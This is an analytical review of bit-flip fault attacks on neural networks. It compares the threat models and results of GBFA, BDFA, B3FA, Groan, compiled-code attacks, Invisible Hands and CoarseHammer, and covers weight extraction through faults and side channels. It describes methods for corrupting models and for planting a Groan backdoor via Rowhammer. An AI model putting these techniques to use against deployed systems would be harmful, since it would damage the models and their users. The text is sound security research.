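Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao tested four types of graph network, which differ mainly in how a node combines its neighbours' numbers: the graph convolutional network (GCN), the graph attention network (GAT), GraphSAGE and the graph isomorphism network (GIN). The networks sorted scientific papers by subject, using the papers' words and the citations between them. The papers came from two datasets, Cora (2,708 papers in seven categories) and PubMed (19,717 in three).

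They trained the networks and evaluated the attack in PyTorch, a software library, and report no physical fault in any accelerator or memory chip. The experiments therefore measure how changing chosen bits affects a network, but do not test whether someone with physical access could change them.

The table gives test accuracy after an attack on one layer at a stated rate of one weight in ten.

| Network and dataset | Before | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
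|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 81.0% | 68% | 24% | 21% | – | – |
| GCN, PubMed | 78.3% | 41% | 41% | 40% | – | – |
| GAT, Cora | 78.0% | 37% | 40% | 22% | – | – |
| GAT, PubMed | 77.4% | 48% | 47% | 63% | – | – |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 79.8% | 35% | 13% | – | – | – |
| GraphSAGE, PubMed | 76.9% | 42% | 40% | – | – | – |
| GIN, Cora | 64.0% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 15% | 60% |
| GIN, PubMed | 61.3% | 57% | 56% | 56% | 58% | 58% |

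Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time on Cora and 33% on PubMed, so many of these attacks left the network little better than guessing. Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao conclude that deeper layers of GCN and GAT are more vulnerable. That holds for GCN on Cora, but GCN on PubMed shows almost no difference between layers, and the last layer of GAT on PubMed is the least affected. They also describe GIN as consistently more vulnerable, although it lost at most about five points on PubMed.

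Attacks at the same flip rate can take very different amounts of work in different layers. The first layer of GCN on Cora has 91,712 weights and the last has 224, so a rate of one in ten means about 9,171 flips in the first layer and 22 in the last. The 22 flips did far more damage. Because every flip takes effort, the last layer of this network is a much better target than a comparison at equal rates would show.

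The number of flips also determines which results are realistic. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that puts the limit at 24 to 50 precise flips over several hours. The attack on GCN's last layer stays within that limit on both datasets, and the attack on GAT's last layer does so on Cora, with 46 flips. In GIN's third layer, 40 flips reduced accuracy on Cora from 64% to 33%. Most attacks on first layers would take thousands of flips.

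Several printed flip counts don't match the stated rate. The layer sizes follow from the dimensions of the data and the total number of weights. For GCN on Cora, the layers have 91,712, 2,048 and 224 weights, which add up to the paper's total of 93,984.

| Network, dataset and layer | Weights in the layer | One in ten | Printed flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora, layer 1 | 91,712 | 9,171 | 917 |
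| GAT, PubMed, layer 2 | 65,536 | 6,553 | 6 |
| GAT, PubMed, layer 3 | 768 | 76 | 7 |
| GraphSAGE, Cora, layer 1 | 22,928 | 2,292 | 22,928 |
| GraphSAGE, PubMed, layer 1 | 32,000 | 3,200 | 640 |

In some of these cases, digits seem to be missing. The difference matters most for the second layer of GAT on PubMed, where an attack needing six flips would be very efficient but one needing 6,553 would be impractical. It is safer to assume the larger number until someone reruns the experiment.

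The result for the first layer of GCN on Cora is also odd because a 13-point drop in accuracy is small even if the attack flipped only 917 bits. In most of the floating-point networks that Hong and colleagues tested, nearly half the parameters had a bit that could do serious damage on its own. If GBFA usually flipped the top exponent bit, 917 flips should have done much more damage. The paper does not report which bit positions GBFA flipped, so the cause remains unclear.

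The 17% fall in accuracy highlighted in the abstract, from a single flip in the last layer of GraphSAGE on Cora, is relative to the original accuracy. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 66%, or 13.8 percentage points. On PubMed, a single last-layer flip lowered accuracy by about six points. The attack chose the weight at random, from a layer of only 112 weights in the case of Cora, and the paper gives no spread over repeated choices, so another choice might have done much more or much less damage. Random flips did nearly as much damage as GBFA in most of the paper's comparisons.

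Kazemi and Pudukotai Dinakarrao claim in the abstract of the 2026 version that the attack reduces accuracy "by up to 65%". The largest fall in the 2025 results is 66.8 points, or 84% of the original accuracy, for GraphSAGE on Cora. The 65% figure matches neither, so the experiments may have changed between versions.

### The injectivity attack and its label

Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao contrast GBFA with an earlier attack on graph networks, the Injectivity Bit Flip Attack, which they say assumes "full white-box access". Kummer and colleagues' attack targets GIN and uses a property that image classifiers lack.

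GIN can tell graphs apart as well as the *Weisfeiler–Leman test* can, but only if its layers are *injective* on neighbourhoods, meaning that they give different outputs for different neighbourhoods. The test starts with all nodes the same colour, and each round gives a node a new colour based on its old one and those of its neighbours. In a chain of three nodes, the middle node has two neighbours and the ends have one, so their colours differ after one round. The nodes of a triangle keep matching colours, so the test can tell the two graphs apart.

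The attack tries to destroy this ability. The attacker looks for two batches of graphs, Xₐ and X_b, whose outputs from the healthy network differ as much as possible. A progressive bit search then finds the flips that make those outputs as similar as possible:

minimize the distance between Φ(Xₐ) and Φ(X_b)

Here Φ is the network with the flipped bits. The search needs no labels because it only compares the network's outputs with each other.

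Kummer and colleagues changed the goal because the ordinary search worked badly on GIN. On one task of predicting molecular properties, the ordinary search needed 953 flips to ruin the network, and on another it had still not succeeded after 2,662. With the new goal, fewer than 33 flips on average brought the output close to random across eight datasets. The attack usually remained stronger than the ordinary search even when it could choose its inputs from only 1% of the training data. As with GBFA, the attack's inventors have not demonstrated it on hardware. They cite other work to argue that an attacker could flip exactly the chosen bits.

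These counts cannot be compared directly with GBFA's because Kummer and colleagues attacked networks with 8-bit integer weights, where a single flip can have far less effect than in GBFA's 32-bit floating-point weights. Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao decline to compare the two attacks because the datasets differ, but the number format is at least as good a reason. A fairer comparison may be possible, since *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) adapted the injectivity attack to floating-point weights by removing its quantization step.

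The original paper, by Kummer and colleagues, calls its threat model gray-box rather than "white-box", because the attacker knows something about the training data and the general structure of the network. But the search also needs the weights, since it computes gradients and tries out flips on the network itself. Two years later, four of the five researchers described similar assumptions as white-box. In *Crossfire*, a defence for graph networks, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) write that some training data, the network's structure and exact bit flips together "amount to a white box threat model". Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao are therefore right about what the search needs, although their description contradicts the label in the paper they cite.

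By the same standard, GBFA's own label looks doubtful, because its flip rule also needs gradients and bit values. The main difference is that Kummer and colleagues explain where their attacker's knowledge could come from: the model may be public, the attacker may have an identical device, or side channels may leak the parameters. An attacker who obtained the weights in any of these ways could compute the gradients GBFA needs, but would then know the model.

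## The case for assuming the attacker knows only the architecture or a public part

GBFA's attacker has gradients but starts without the architecture. Several other groups assume nearly the reverse, because owners guard some parts of a model much more closely than others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, argue that companies train their weights on private data and treat those weights as their main intellectual property, whereas most commercial networks follow a published design. According to Abumandour and colleagues, an attacker may be able to recover a hidden design from another process on the same machine, from the compiled program or, for a language model, by querying the model.

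This assumption applies to owners who trained their own weights, or who trained a private part on top of a public one, but not to those who run a downloaded model unchanged.

Without the weights or any inputs, an attacker can't compute gradients in the ordinary way. Researchers have found substitutes for both, and some work much better than others.

### Synthetic images in place of test data

Data is the easiest part of the attacker's knowledge to replace. *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and every weight but has no training or test data, as might happen with a model trained on medical records.

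Their attacker makes up the data. Many image classifiers contain *batch normalization* layers, which rescale activations using averages collected during training. The layers keep those averages, so the model itself holds a rough statistical trace of its training data. The attacker starts with images of random noise, gives each one a random label, and adjusts the pixels to minimize

α × (mismatch with the stored averages) + β × (the network's loss on the random labels)

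The first term makes the images produce activations like those of real training images, and the second makes the network's predictions for them match the labels. The constants α and β weight the two terms. The attacker then runs the ordinary progressive bit search on the finished images.

Ghavami and colleagues tested this on two 8-bit networks and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the accuracy after 30 bit flips, averaged over five runs.

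| Network and dataset | Before | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

Synthetic images worked about as well as real ones on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, but VGG-16's accuracy after the attack was roughly twice as high with synthetic images as with real ones. This may be because VGG-16 has 13 batch normalization layers, compared with 53 in ResNet-50, so the attacker has fewer averages to match.

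The method fails without the stored averages. Abumandour and colleagues mention that TFLite, a common framework for running small models, merges batch normalization into the preceding layer, so an attacker who reads the deployed model may not find them. Language models mostly use other kinds of normalization, which store no averages. Still, an attacker's lack of data is a fairly small obstacle, since the gradient search needs so few images.

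### Weights recovered in part

Partial knowledge of the weights is a more problematic assumption. Three years later, much the same group (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) proposed an attack called B3FA in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*. The attacker runs an ordinary process on the victim's machine and at first knows nothing about the model. They recover the architecture through one side channel, leak some of the weight bits through another, and never obtain any data. Most of the tests assume that 60 to 90% of the weight bits leak.

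The attacker guesses the unknown bits by assuming that each weight is as close to zero as the known bits allow, because most trained weights are small. If the attacker has recovered an 8-bit weight as 01??0010, setting the unknown bits to zero gives 01000010, or 66. For a negative weight, the attacker sets the unknown bits to one, because −1 is 11111111 in two's complement.

Size then takes the place of the gradient. Each convolutional layer consists of *filters*, small blocks of weights that slide across the image. The attacker scores each filter by

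score = √(sum of the squared weights) ÷ (number of weights)

and flips the sign bit of the largest weight in the highest-scoring filter. A code of 100 becomes −28, so the flip shrinks one of the network's strongest weights and reverses its sign.

When the attacker had 80% of the bits, 20 flips reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, from 69.8% to about 8% on CIFAR-100. With 60%, 20 flips reduced it to about 50%. The larger ResNet-50 still classified around 40% of images correctly after 100 flips when the attacker had 60% of the bits.

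Ghavami and colleagues also ran the gradient search of Rakin and colleagues on partly recovered weights. With 90% of the bits, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by at most 2% after 100 flips, while B3FA lowered it by 44% after 20. This is weaker evidence for ranking by size than it looks, because the two searches worked from different copies of the model. For the gradient search, Ghavami and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random. If one bit in ten is missing at random, 57% of the 8-bit weights lack at least one bit, and random filling gives about one weight in twenty the wrong sign. Gradients computed on such a damaged copy are probably of little use, and the gradient search might have done considerably better on the near-zero copy that B3FA used.

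### A public encoder with a private decoder

Often the attacker knows the weights of one part of the model but not another. Developers who can't afford to train a large image model take a published *encoder*, which turns an image into a list of features, and train only a small *decoder*, which turns the features into an answer. Wang, Tang and colleagues designed the Groan attack for such models (*Tossing in the Dark*, 2024).

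Their gray-box attacker knows every weight in the encoder but nothing about the decoder except its task. The attacker can map the encoder's file into memory as read-only and send images to the victim's service, which returns only a label. The attacker also has a small collection of images similar to those the decoder was trained on.

The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that gives any image with a certain patch the label the attacker chose, while other images keep their correct labels. The loss depends on the final label, so the attacker can't compute its gradient from the encoder alone. Groan's attacker therefore trains a substitute decoder on top of the real encoder, using the victim's outputs as labels. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the substitute to the encoder and flips bits there.

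How well this works depends heavily on which images the attacker sends. Groan starts with random images, then uses images that the substitute model classifies with low confidence, and ends with patched images close to the boundary of the target class. Wang and colleagues compared this sequence with purely random queries on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, allowing 3,000 queries in each case.

| | Groan's queries | Random queries |
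|---|---|---|
| Patched images that got the chosen label | 89–93% | 54–67% |
| Accuracy on other images | 84–87% | 61–77% |

In tests on the substitute, the backdoors from random queries had worked on more than 91% of patched images, so an attacker testing offline would not have known that they would do so much worse on the real model.

In the full tests, Groan needed 11 to 136 bit flips across six networks, and Wang and colleagues made them with Rowhammer on real memory chips. The largest network, an image model with 632 million parameters, needed 136. After those flips, it gave 91.6% of patched images the attacker's chosen label, and its accuracy on images without the patch fell from 79.9% to 76.0%. The patch covers about a tenth of the image, so it is easy to notice.

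The attacker's images came from the same benchmark as the victim's, which is probably the most generous assumption here. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals share a language model trained on medical text and keep their decoders private. An outsider would struggle to collect similar patient records. Groan's attacker needs to know less of the model than a white-box attacker but needs more data than B3FA's.

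### Attacking the code of a compiled model

An attacker who knows none of the weights can attack the compiled program instead. Compilers such as Amazon's TVM and Meta's Glow turn a trained network into machine code that depends mostly on the network's structure. Chen and colleagues flip bits in that code. Their attacker shares a machine with the victim and knows the network's structure, but has no weights, training data or access to the victim's files.

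In place of gradients, the attacker uses stand-ins:

1. The attacker builds several networks with the victim's structure, trains each on random noise with random labels, and compiles them.
2. In the first stand-in, the attacker flips every bit of the code in turn and notes which flips reduce the network to guessing without crashing it.
3. The attacker tries only those bits on the next stand-in, drops the ones that do no harm there, and continues until a list remains that damages all of them.
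4. The attacker flips a bit from this list in the victim's program and sends ordinary inputs to see whether it worked.

Trying every bit is practical because the code is short. A compiled ResNet-50 had about 312,000 bits of code, whereas its weights, at 8 bits each, would take up about 188 million.

The attacker can train the stand-in networks on noise because they don't need to perform any useful task. Whatever a network learns, training makes it rely on some parts of its input more than others. If a bit flip ends a loop early and the program skips part of each input, it is likely to damage any network that relies on the skipped part. A network with random weights relies on its input more evenly, so the damage can go unnoticed.

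Flipping a bit from the list broke the victim model about 70% of the time, compared with 2% for a bit chosen at random. The attacker needed 1.4 flips on average, which is about what a 70% chance per flip implies. Quantization only somewhat reduced the share of code bits that were damaging on their own, from 2–3% in the full-precision image classifiers to 0.5–2.2% in the quantized ones.

The stand-ins are useful only if their code matches the victim's, so the attacker must also know which compiler the victim used, and probably its version and settings. In the experiments, both used the same compiler. "Structure only" therefore fairly describes what the attacker knows about the *model*, but it leaves out what the attacker knows about the software.

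### Invisible Hands and the public copy

Invisible Hands, an attack by Almalky and colleagues, flips weights in language models. Their gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the victim's weights, and so feeds public text to a public model of the same design.

Two scores replace the gradients. The first picks out a layer. For each layer, the attacker measures how much the standard deviation of the activations changes between its input and its output, and chooses the layer where it changes most. The second score ranks the weights within that layer:

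score = |w| × ‖A‖

Here w is the weight and ‖A‖ is the size of the activations it multiplies (the square root of the sum of their squares over the sample text). A weight of 0.5 scores 100 if its activations have size 200, but only 1 if they have size 2. Language models have a few very large activations, and corrupting a weight that multiplies one of these should do more harm than corrupting most other weights. Finally, the attacker tries flipping the top bit of each leading candidate in the copy and keeps the flip that does the most damage.

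This method doesn't need a backward pass. Almalky and colleagues estimate that it uses about 34 GB of memory for a model with 8 billion parameters, half of what a gradient search needs.

The flips they found were very damaging. They measured the effect partly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. These are the results for models with 4-bit weights:

| Model | Flips | MMLU before | MMLU after |
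|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 39.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 41.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 12 | 50.1% | 23.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 56.9% | 22.9% |

Models with 8-bit weights took at most 16 flips.

All this helps a real attacker only if the damaging weights are in the same places in the victim's model as in the public one, which the experiments don't test. Almalky and colleagues describe no victim that was fine-tuned or trained separately, so the tested victims apparently had the same weights as the public models. They varied the data instead. Bits chosen with one set of science questions also ruined the models on other tasks, and four different datasets led to nearly the same choice of weights. That is good evidence that the attacker doesn't need the victim's data, but it leaves open whether the attacker needs the victim's weights. Almalky and colleagues state that the locations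 stay the same after fine-tuning, but they report no test on a fine-tuned model.

The claim about weights was also added late. In the first version of the paper, *Ghosting Your LLM*, the title listed only gradients and data as things the attacker lacks, and the attack diagram showed the attacker working offline on "a copy of the model".

The architecture can't determine where the damaging weights are, although Almalky and colleagues attribute the weakness to it. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's architecture and outputs unchanged but moves any damaging weight attached to either neuron. Two companies that train the same design from scratch will generally end up with different arrangements, so a list of damaging weights' locations in one model should be of little use against the other.

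Fine-tuning starts from the public weights and usually changes each of them only slightly, so fault locations found on the public model may well still work on the fine-tuned copy. The threat model is therefore believable, though still untested, for a lightly fine-tuned copy of a public model, but not for a private model that shares only a public design.

Almalky and colleagues also tried to cause a more specific error, this time giving the attacker the test set. After 2 to 10 bit flips, the attack reached success rates of 90 to 100% in three 8-bit models on questions associated with one answer, C. But they counted any wrong answer to these questions as a success, and a broken model that always answered A would also get every question whose answer is C wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attacker can steer a model towards a chosen answer.

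### CoarseHammer and the parameters kept at high precision

Abumandour and colleagues avoid the problem of location by attacking parameters whose location depends on the architecture, not on the weight values. Their attack, CoarseHammer, assumes an attacker who runs an unprivileged process on the victim's machine, can send queries, and knows which operations the network performs and the shape of each group of parameters. The attacker has no weights, gradients, training data or test data, and does not know settings such as the learning rate. The victim may keep training the model during the attack.

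The targets are the few groups of parameters that quantized networks keep at high precision, which in image classifiers are mainly the 32-bit biases. A layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds up the products in a 32-bit total, and the bias joins that total, so it uses the same fine scale. The scale is the product of the weight scale and the activation scale. Flipping bit k of the bias changes its value by

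± (weight scale) × (activation scale) × 2^k

With a weight scale of 0.01 and an activation scale of 0.02, one step of the bias equals 0.0002. Flipping bit 5 changes the bias by 0.0064, which hardly matters. Flipping bit 20 changes it by about 210. If the layer's output also uses a scale of 0.02, it can only range from −2.56 to 2.54, so a change of 210 forces it to one end of that range. Flipping any of the top 17 bits, more than half of the total, shifts the output by more than the width of the range.

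A bias also affects more of the network than a weight does. The layer adds the bias to every output of a *channel* (the results of one filter across the whole image) for every input, while a weight affects the output only through the activations it multiplies.

Across six image classifiers, the squared change in the network's outputs was 65 to 12,000 times as large after a random bit flip in a typical group of biases as after one in a typical group of 8-bit weights. In ResNet-18, a single random flip lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points when it hit the high-precision parameters and by zero when it hit the weights.

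For language models, the targets are the normalization weights, which rescale the activations between layers, and the biases in the attention layers.

#### Results under ideal placement

Abumandour and colleagues first assumed *ideal placement*, meaning that every bit the attacker picks flips, to separate the choice of target from the difficulty of hitting it. The attacker picked bits at random from the high-precision parameters, up to 32 for an image classifier and 64 for a language model. A run succeeded if accuracy fell to *chance*, the score of a model that always gives the most common answer.

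| | Six image classifiers | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 22,600 to 23.5 million | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Lowest success rate for any model | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Most flips in a median successful run | 14 (ResNet-50) | 24 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |

For comparison, spreading 64 random flips over all the parameters hardly changed the median accuracy of five of the six classifiers, and reduced the language models to chance in at most 12.5% of runs. The sixth classifier, a small speech model called DS-CNN, fell to chance in 33.4% of runs. Nearly a tenth of its bits are in 32-bit parameters, so random flips hit those parameters more often.

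The number format may explain why language models took more flips. Some of them store their normalization weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. If such a weight is below 2, only one of its 32 bits, the top exponent bit, makes it enormous when flipped. If only that bit mattered, 64 random flips would hit at least one such bit in about 87% of runs, not far from the lowest measured rate of 81.5%.

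Unlike Almalky and colleagues, Abumandour and colleagues tested models whose weights change. They kept training the six classifiers for 50 rounds and flipped up to four bits at the start of each round. Training altered as many as 40% of the 8-bit weights, but accuracy still fell to chance in every run on four of the classifiers. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 partly recovered between flips, and fell to chance in 92% and 44% of runs, respectively. The attacker could make far more than 32 flips, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

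#### What the attacker still needs

The attacker has to know the format in which the network's parameters are stored as well as its layers, because the same network can be stored in different formats. This requires little extra knowledge, since the usual formats treat the same groups of parameters specially. When Abumandour and colleagues reduced the weights of Llama-3.2-3B to 6 and 4 bits, the normalization weights were left unchanged, and the attack succeeded in 96% of runs in both cases.

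For accelerators, a bigger limitation is where the parameters are stored. CoarseHammer uses Rowhammer, so it needs the biases or normalization weights to be in DRAM. These take up so little space that a designer can easily keep them on the chip, and Abumandour and colleagues note that a paper on an earlier attack showed them there. Abumandour and colleagues carried out the full attack on an ordinary computer, and the median run reduced all four language models to chance-level performance. Someone with physical access might reach on-chip memory by other means.

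CoarseHammer's attacker also can't choose which error the network makes. Random bit flips in the biases will ruin a network, but they won't plant a backdoor like Groan's or make it give a particular wrong answer.

### No single order of strength

The table lists what these attackers and GBFA's each have or obtain. It treats the public model in Invisible Hands separately from the victim's own model.

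| Attack | Access | Architecture | Weights | Gradients | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDFA (Ghavami and colleagues) | memory faults, route not specified | yes | yes | yes, on synthetic images | no | no |
| B3FA (Ghavami and colleagues) | same machine | yes, by side channel | in part, by side channel | no | no | no |
| Groan (Wang and colleagues) | same machine, queries | encoder only | encoder only | approximate, through a substitute decoder | no | small sample of similar images |
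| Compiled models (Chen and colleagues) | same machine, queries | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Invisible Hands (Almalky and colleagues) | same machine | yes | those of a public model | no | no | only for a chosen error |
| CoarseHammer (Abumandour and colleagues) | same machine, queries | yes | no | no | no | no |
| GBFA | physical | not at the start | no | yes | no | yes |

One attacker is clearly stronger than another only if the first has everything the second has. Some pairs in the table meet this condition for knowledge of the model. For example, BDFA's attacker knows everything about the model that CoarseHammer's attacker does, and also knows the weights.

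The four attacks whose inventors call them gray-box (Groan, Chen and colleagues' attack on compiled models, Invisible Hands and GBFA) can't be ranked by how much the attacker knows. GBFA's attacker has gradients, test data and the device itself, but starts without the architecture, which is the one thing Chen and colleagues require. Groan's attacker has the encoder's exact weights but no information about the decoder's design, while Chen and colleagues' attacker knows the whole design but none of the weights.

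Ranking them anyway would mean deciding how useful a test set is compared with, say, a list of layers, which depends on the attacker's goal. A test set doesn't help an attacker who flips biases at random to ruin a network, but Almalky and colleagues had to provide one when they wanted to cause a particular error.

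## Whether an attacker can have gradients without having the model

GBFA's attacker has the gradients and the test data but supposedly knows nothing about the model. These assumptions contradict each other in a network with a single weight w, where the gradient is (wx − t)x for input x and target t. An attacker who knows that x is 2, t is 3 and the gradient is −4 can solve (2w − 3) × 2 = −4 to get w = 0.5.

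With larger networks, it is less clear that having gradients amounts to having the model, because an attacker might have the gradients for only one layer, or only averages over many inputs. Whether it is consistent to assume that an attacker has gradients but not the model therefore depends on which gradients the attacker has and where they came from.

### What the last layer's gradient requires

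Most classifiers end with a linear layer and a *softmax*, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Let h be the list of numbers entering the layer and W its weights, so that the scores are z = Wh (leaving out the bias). The probability of class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Let y be a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The usual loss is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Its slope with respect to each score is p_k − y_k. Raising the weight W_ki by a small amount raises the score z_k by h_i times that amount, so the slope for that weight is (p_k − y_k)h_i. For the whole layer at once,

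∂L/∂W = (p − y)hᵀ

Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second class is correct. Then p − y is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). If h is (2, 0.5), the gradients are 1.4 and 0.35 for the first class's two weights, and −1.6 and −0.4 for the second class's.

W does not appear in the formula. The attacker needs the probabilities, the label and h. The device may return the probabilities, and the label comes with the test data. Computing h requires all the earlier weights, but an attacker who can read activations from the accelerator's memory could read h there instead. So an attacker could have exact gradients for the last layer without knowing any of the weights.

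This attacker would not stay ignorant for long, though, because h and p together reveal W. For any two classes j and k,

log(p_j ÷ p_k) = (W_j − W_k) · h

and the weights are the only unknowns. Sixteen numbers enter the last layer of GBFA's GraphSAGE network on Cora, so sixteen inputs with linearly independent values of h are enough to solve for the differences between the classes' weights. The attacker still can't tell whether the same amount has been added to every class's weights, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. This matters to a fault attacker, because the bits in memory depend on the weights themselves.

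Having the gradient instead of h makes little difference. In the example, dividing the first class's gradients by 0.7 gives h. Gradients averaged over a batch of inputs reveal less, because a sum of many such products is harder to separate into its terms.

The layer before the last is more demanding. If its input is x, its gradient is

∂L/∂W₁ = (Wᵀ(p − y) ⊙ r)xᵀ

where r has a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This formula does contain W. In general, the gradient for a layer depends on the weights of all the layers after it. An attacker who computes gradients for the whole network therefore needs every layer's weights except the first's, and needs those too unless they can read the activations.

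### Input gradients and weight gradients

Research on explaining a model's decisions uses a different gradient, which measures how the output changes as the *input* changes. For a linear model with output w · x, the gradient with respect to the input is w, so a single input gradient reveals all the weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is x, the input the attacker supplied.

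*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how to reconstruct a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons from a service that returns input gradients as explanations. As long as the same neurons stay active, such a network is linear and its input gradient is constant. When one neuron switches on or off, the gradient jumps by exactly that neuron's contribution. The attacker finds these jumps by binary search along a line, then works out their signs. For h hidden neurons, this takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

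Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match a model's gradients as well as its outputs. The copy of a small convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. For two larger image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold.

A service like this gives an attacker gradients without the model, at least at first. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* that neither usual label fits such a service, because "black-box" understates what it reveals and "white-box" wrongly implies that the attacker has the parameters. They propose stating separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the deployed system returns.

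That defence doesn't apply to GBFA, which ranks bits by the gradient with respect to the stored weights. Input gradients would help a GBFA attacker only indirectly, by making it easier to train a copy of the model.

### Whether the accelerator holds any gradients

An accelerator that only runs inference computes activations and outputs. It has no labels and performs no backward pass, so it holds no weight gradients for an attacker to steal. Physical access to it may still help the attacker get what they need to compute gradients.

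Even a chip that can train holds gradients only during training. The attacker in *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* corrupts trained weights, and the threat model assumes that training was free of faults before the attack, so the network seems to have finished training by then.

If the device does go on training, the assumption could be literally true. But then the attacker could probably get the weights as well. A simple training step is

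new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

so the device needs the weight and the gradient at about the same time, and someone who can read one from memory can probably read the other. The attacker could even work out the gradient from the weights. If a weight falls from 0.500 to 0.498 at a learning rate of 0.01, its gradient was 0.2. (More elaborate training rules make this harder.) These gradients would also describe the device's latest training examples instead of the attacker's test set, and further training might repair some of the damage, as Abumandour and colleagues saw with their two ResNets.

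When several machines train a model together, they may send each other gradients, so someone who taps the link could see the gradients but not the weights. Oksuz and colleagues class such leaks as privileged access, because these gradients normally exist only during training. It is consistent to assume that this attacker has gradients without the model, but the attacker has little in common with someone who owns an accelerator running a trained network.

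### Recovering the weights first

In the remaining routes, the attacker gets gradients from a model they can analyse. The easiest route is to use a public model, whose gradients are exact if the victim runs it unchanged and approximate if the victim has fine-tuned it.

Victims often change only part of a public model, so an attacker who already has that model needs to extract only the changed part. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point to low-rank adaptation, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of weights.

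#### With faults

The SNIFF attack (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) deals with the case where the victim has replaced and retrained only the last layer. The attacker buys a few copies of the device and sees the probabilities that the network returns. The earlier layers are public, so the attacker can compute their output, h, for any input.

The attacker first runs an input normally. On a second run, a fault reverses the sign of one product, h_i × w, in the last layer. This lowers one score by 2h_i w and leaves the others alone. The odds of that class, p ÷ (1 − p), therefore change by a factor that depends only on h_i and w, so

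w = ln(normal odds ÷ faulty odds) ÷ (2h_i)

Suppose h_i is 2 and the fault lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2. The odds fall by a factor of four, from 1 to 0.25, so the weight is ln 4 ÷ 4, or about 0.35.

The attacker needs one fault to recover each weight. In a ResNet-50, a new ten-class last layer has 2,048 × 10 = 20,480 weights, plus ten biases that the attacker recovers in the same way. In a simulation with 64-bit numbers and perfectly placed faults, the parameters recovered from eleven image classifiers were off by at most 10⁻¹³. The results would be less exact on a device that rounds its probabilities, and the attacker couldn't use the formula on a device that returns only a label.

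Researchers have since extracted weights with physical faults. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks, two of which aimed at extraction. In 2024, Hector and colleagues used a laser to extract weights from a 32-bit microcontroller, with a method that had earlier forced bits to 1 as the processor loaded weights. In principle, such a fault reveals a bit's value because it changes nothing if the bit was already 1. In 2026, Mun and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses to extract weights and biases from output layers on an 8-bit microcontroller. The listed attacks on FPGAs and the Neural Compute Stick aimed only at misclassification.

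#### From power use and radiation

An attacker can also recover weights without injecting faults, usually by measuring the device's power use while feeding it known inputs. For each guess at a weight, the attacker works out the products the chip would compute and estimates how much power it would use. The right guess is the one whose estimates best match the measurements.

Méndez Real and Salvador describe a 2019 attack by Batina and colleagues that recovered the weights of a small network on a microcontroller with an average error of 0.0025, without knowing the architecture beforehand. Gradients computed from such weights would probably be close to the true ones. If the victim stored 8-bit weights in steps of 0.01, an error of 0.0025 would usually still lead to the right bits. They also describe a 2021 attack by Maji and colleagues that recovered fixed-point weights exactly, but assumed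 that the attacker already knew the architecture.

Recovering all 32 bits of a floating-point weight is harder, because so many candidate values are close together. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one such weight on a microcontroller. They succeeded 99% of the time with 171 power recordings and every time with 263 or more. Their attacker knows the architecture, chooses the inputs, and first practises on a device of the same type loaded with weights the attacker chose. The practice took 50,000 recordings and used the same physical board as the attack, which makes the task easier.

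The network had 67 weights, and the one recovered is in the first layer, where the attacker controls the input directly. The inputs to later layers depend on the earlier weights, so an attacker has to work through the network layer by layer, and any mistakes may carry over into later layers.

Accelerators make this harder because they perform many multiplications at once, so the signals overlap. *BarraCUDA* (2023) nevertheless describes recovering weights and biases from a small GPU by measuring its radiation. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that this attack took about 15 million recordings over ten days, and that the attacker knew the architecture and chose the inputs. Horvath and colleagues extended extraction to Tensor Cores, the GPU units for multiplying matrices, using a network with two convolutional layers. They reduced the number of recordings by combining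 the many products that involve the same weight. A similar method might work on a graph network, because all its nodes share the same weights.

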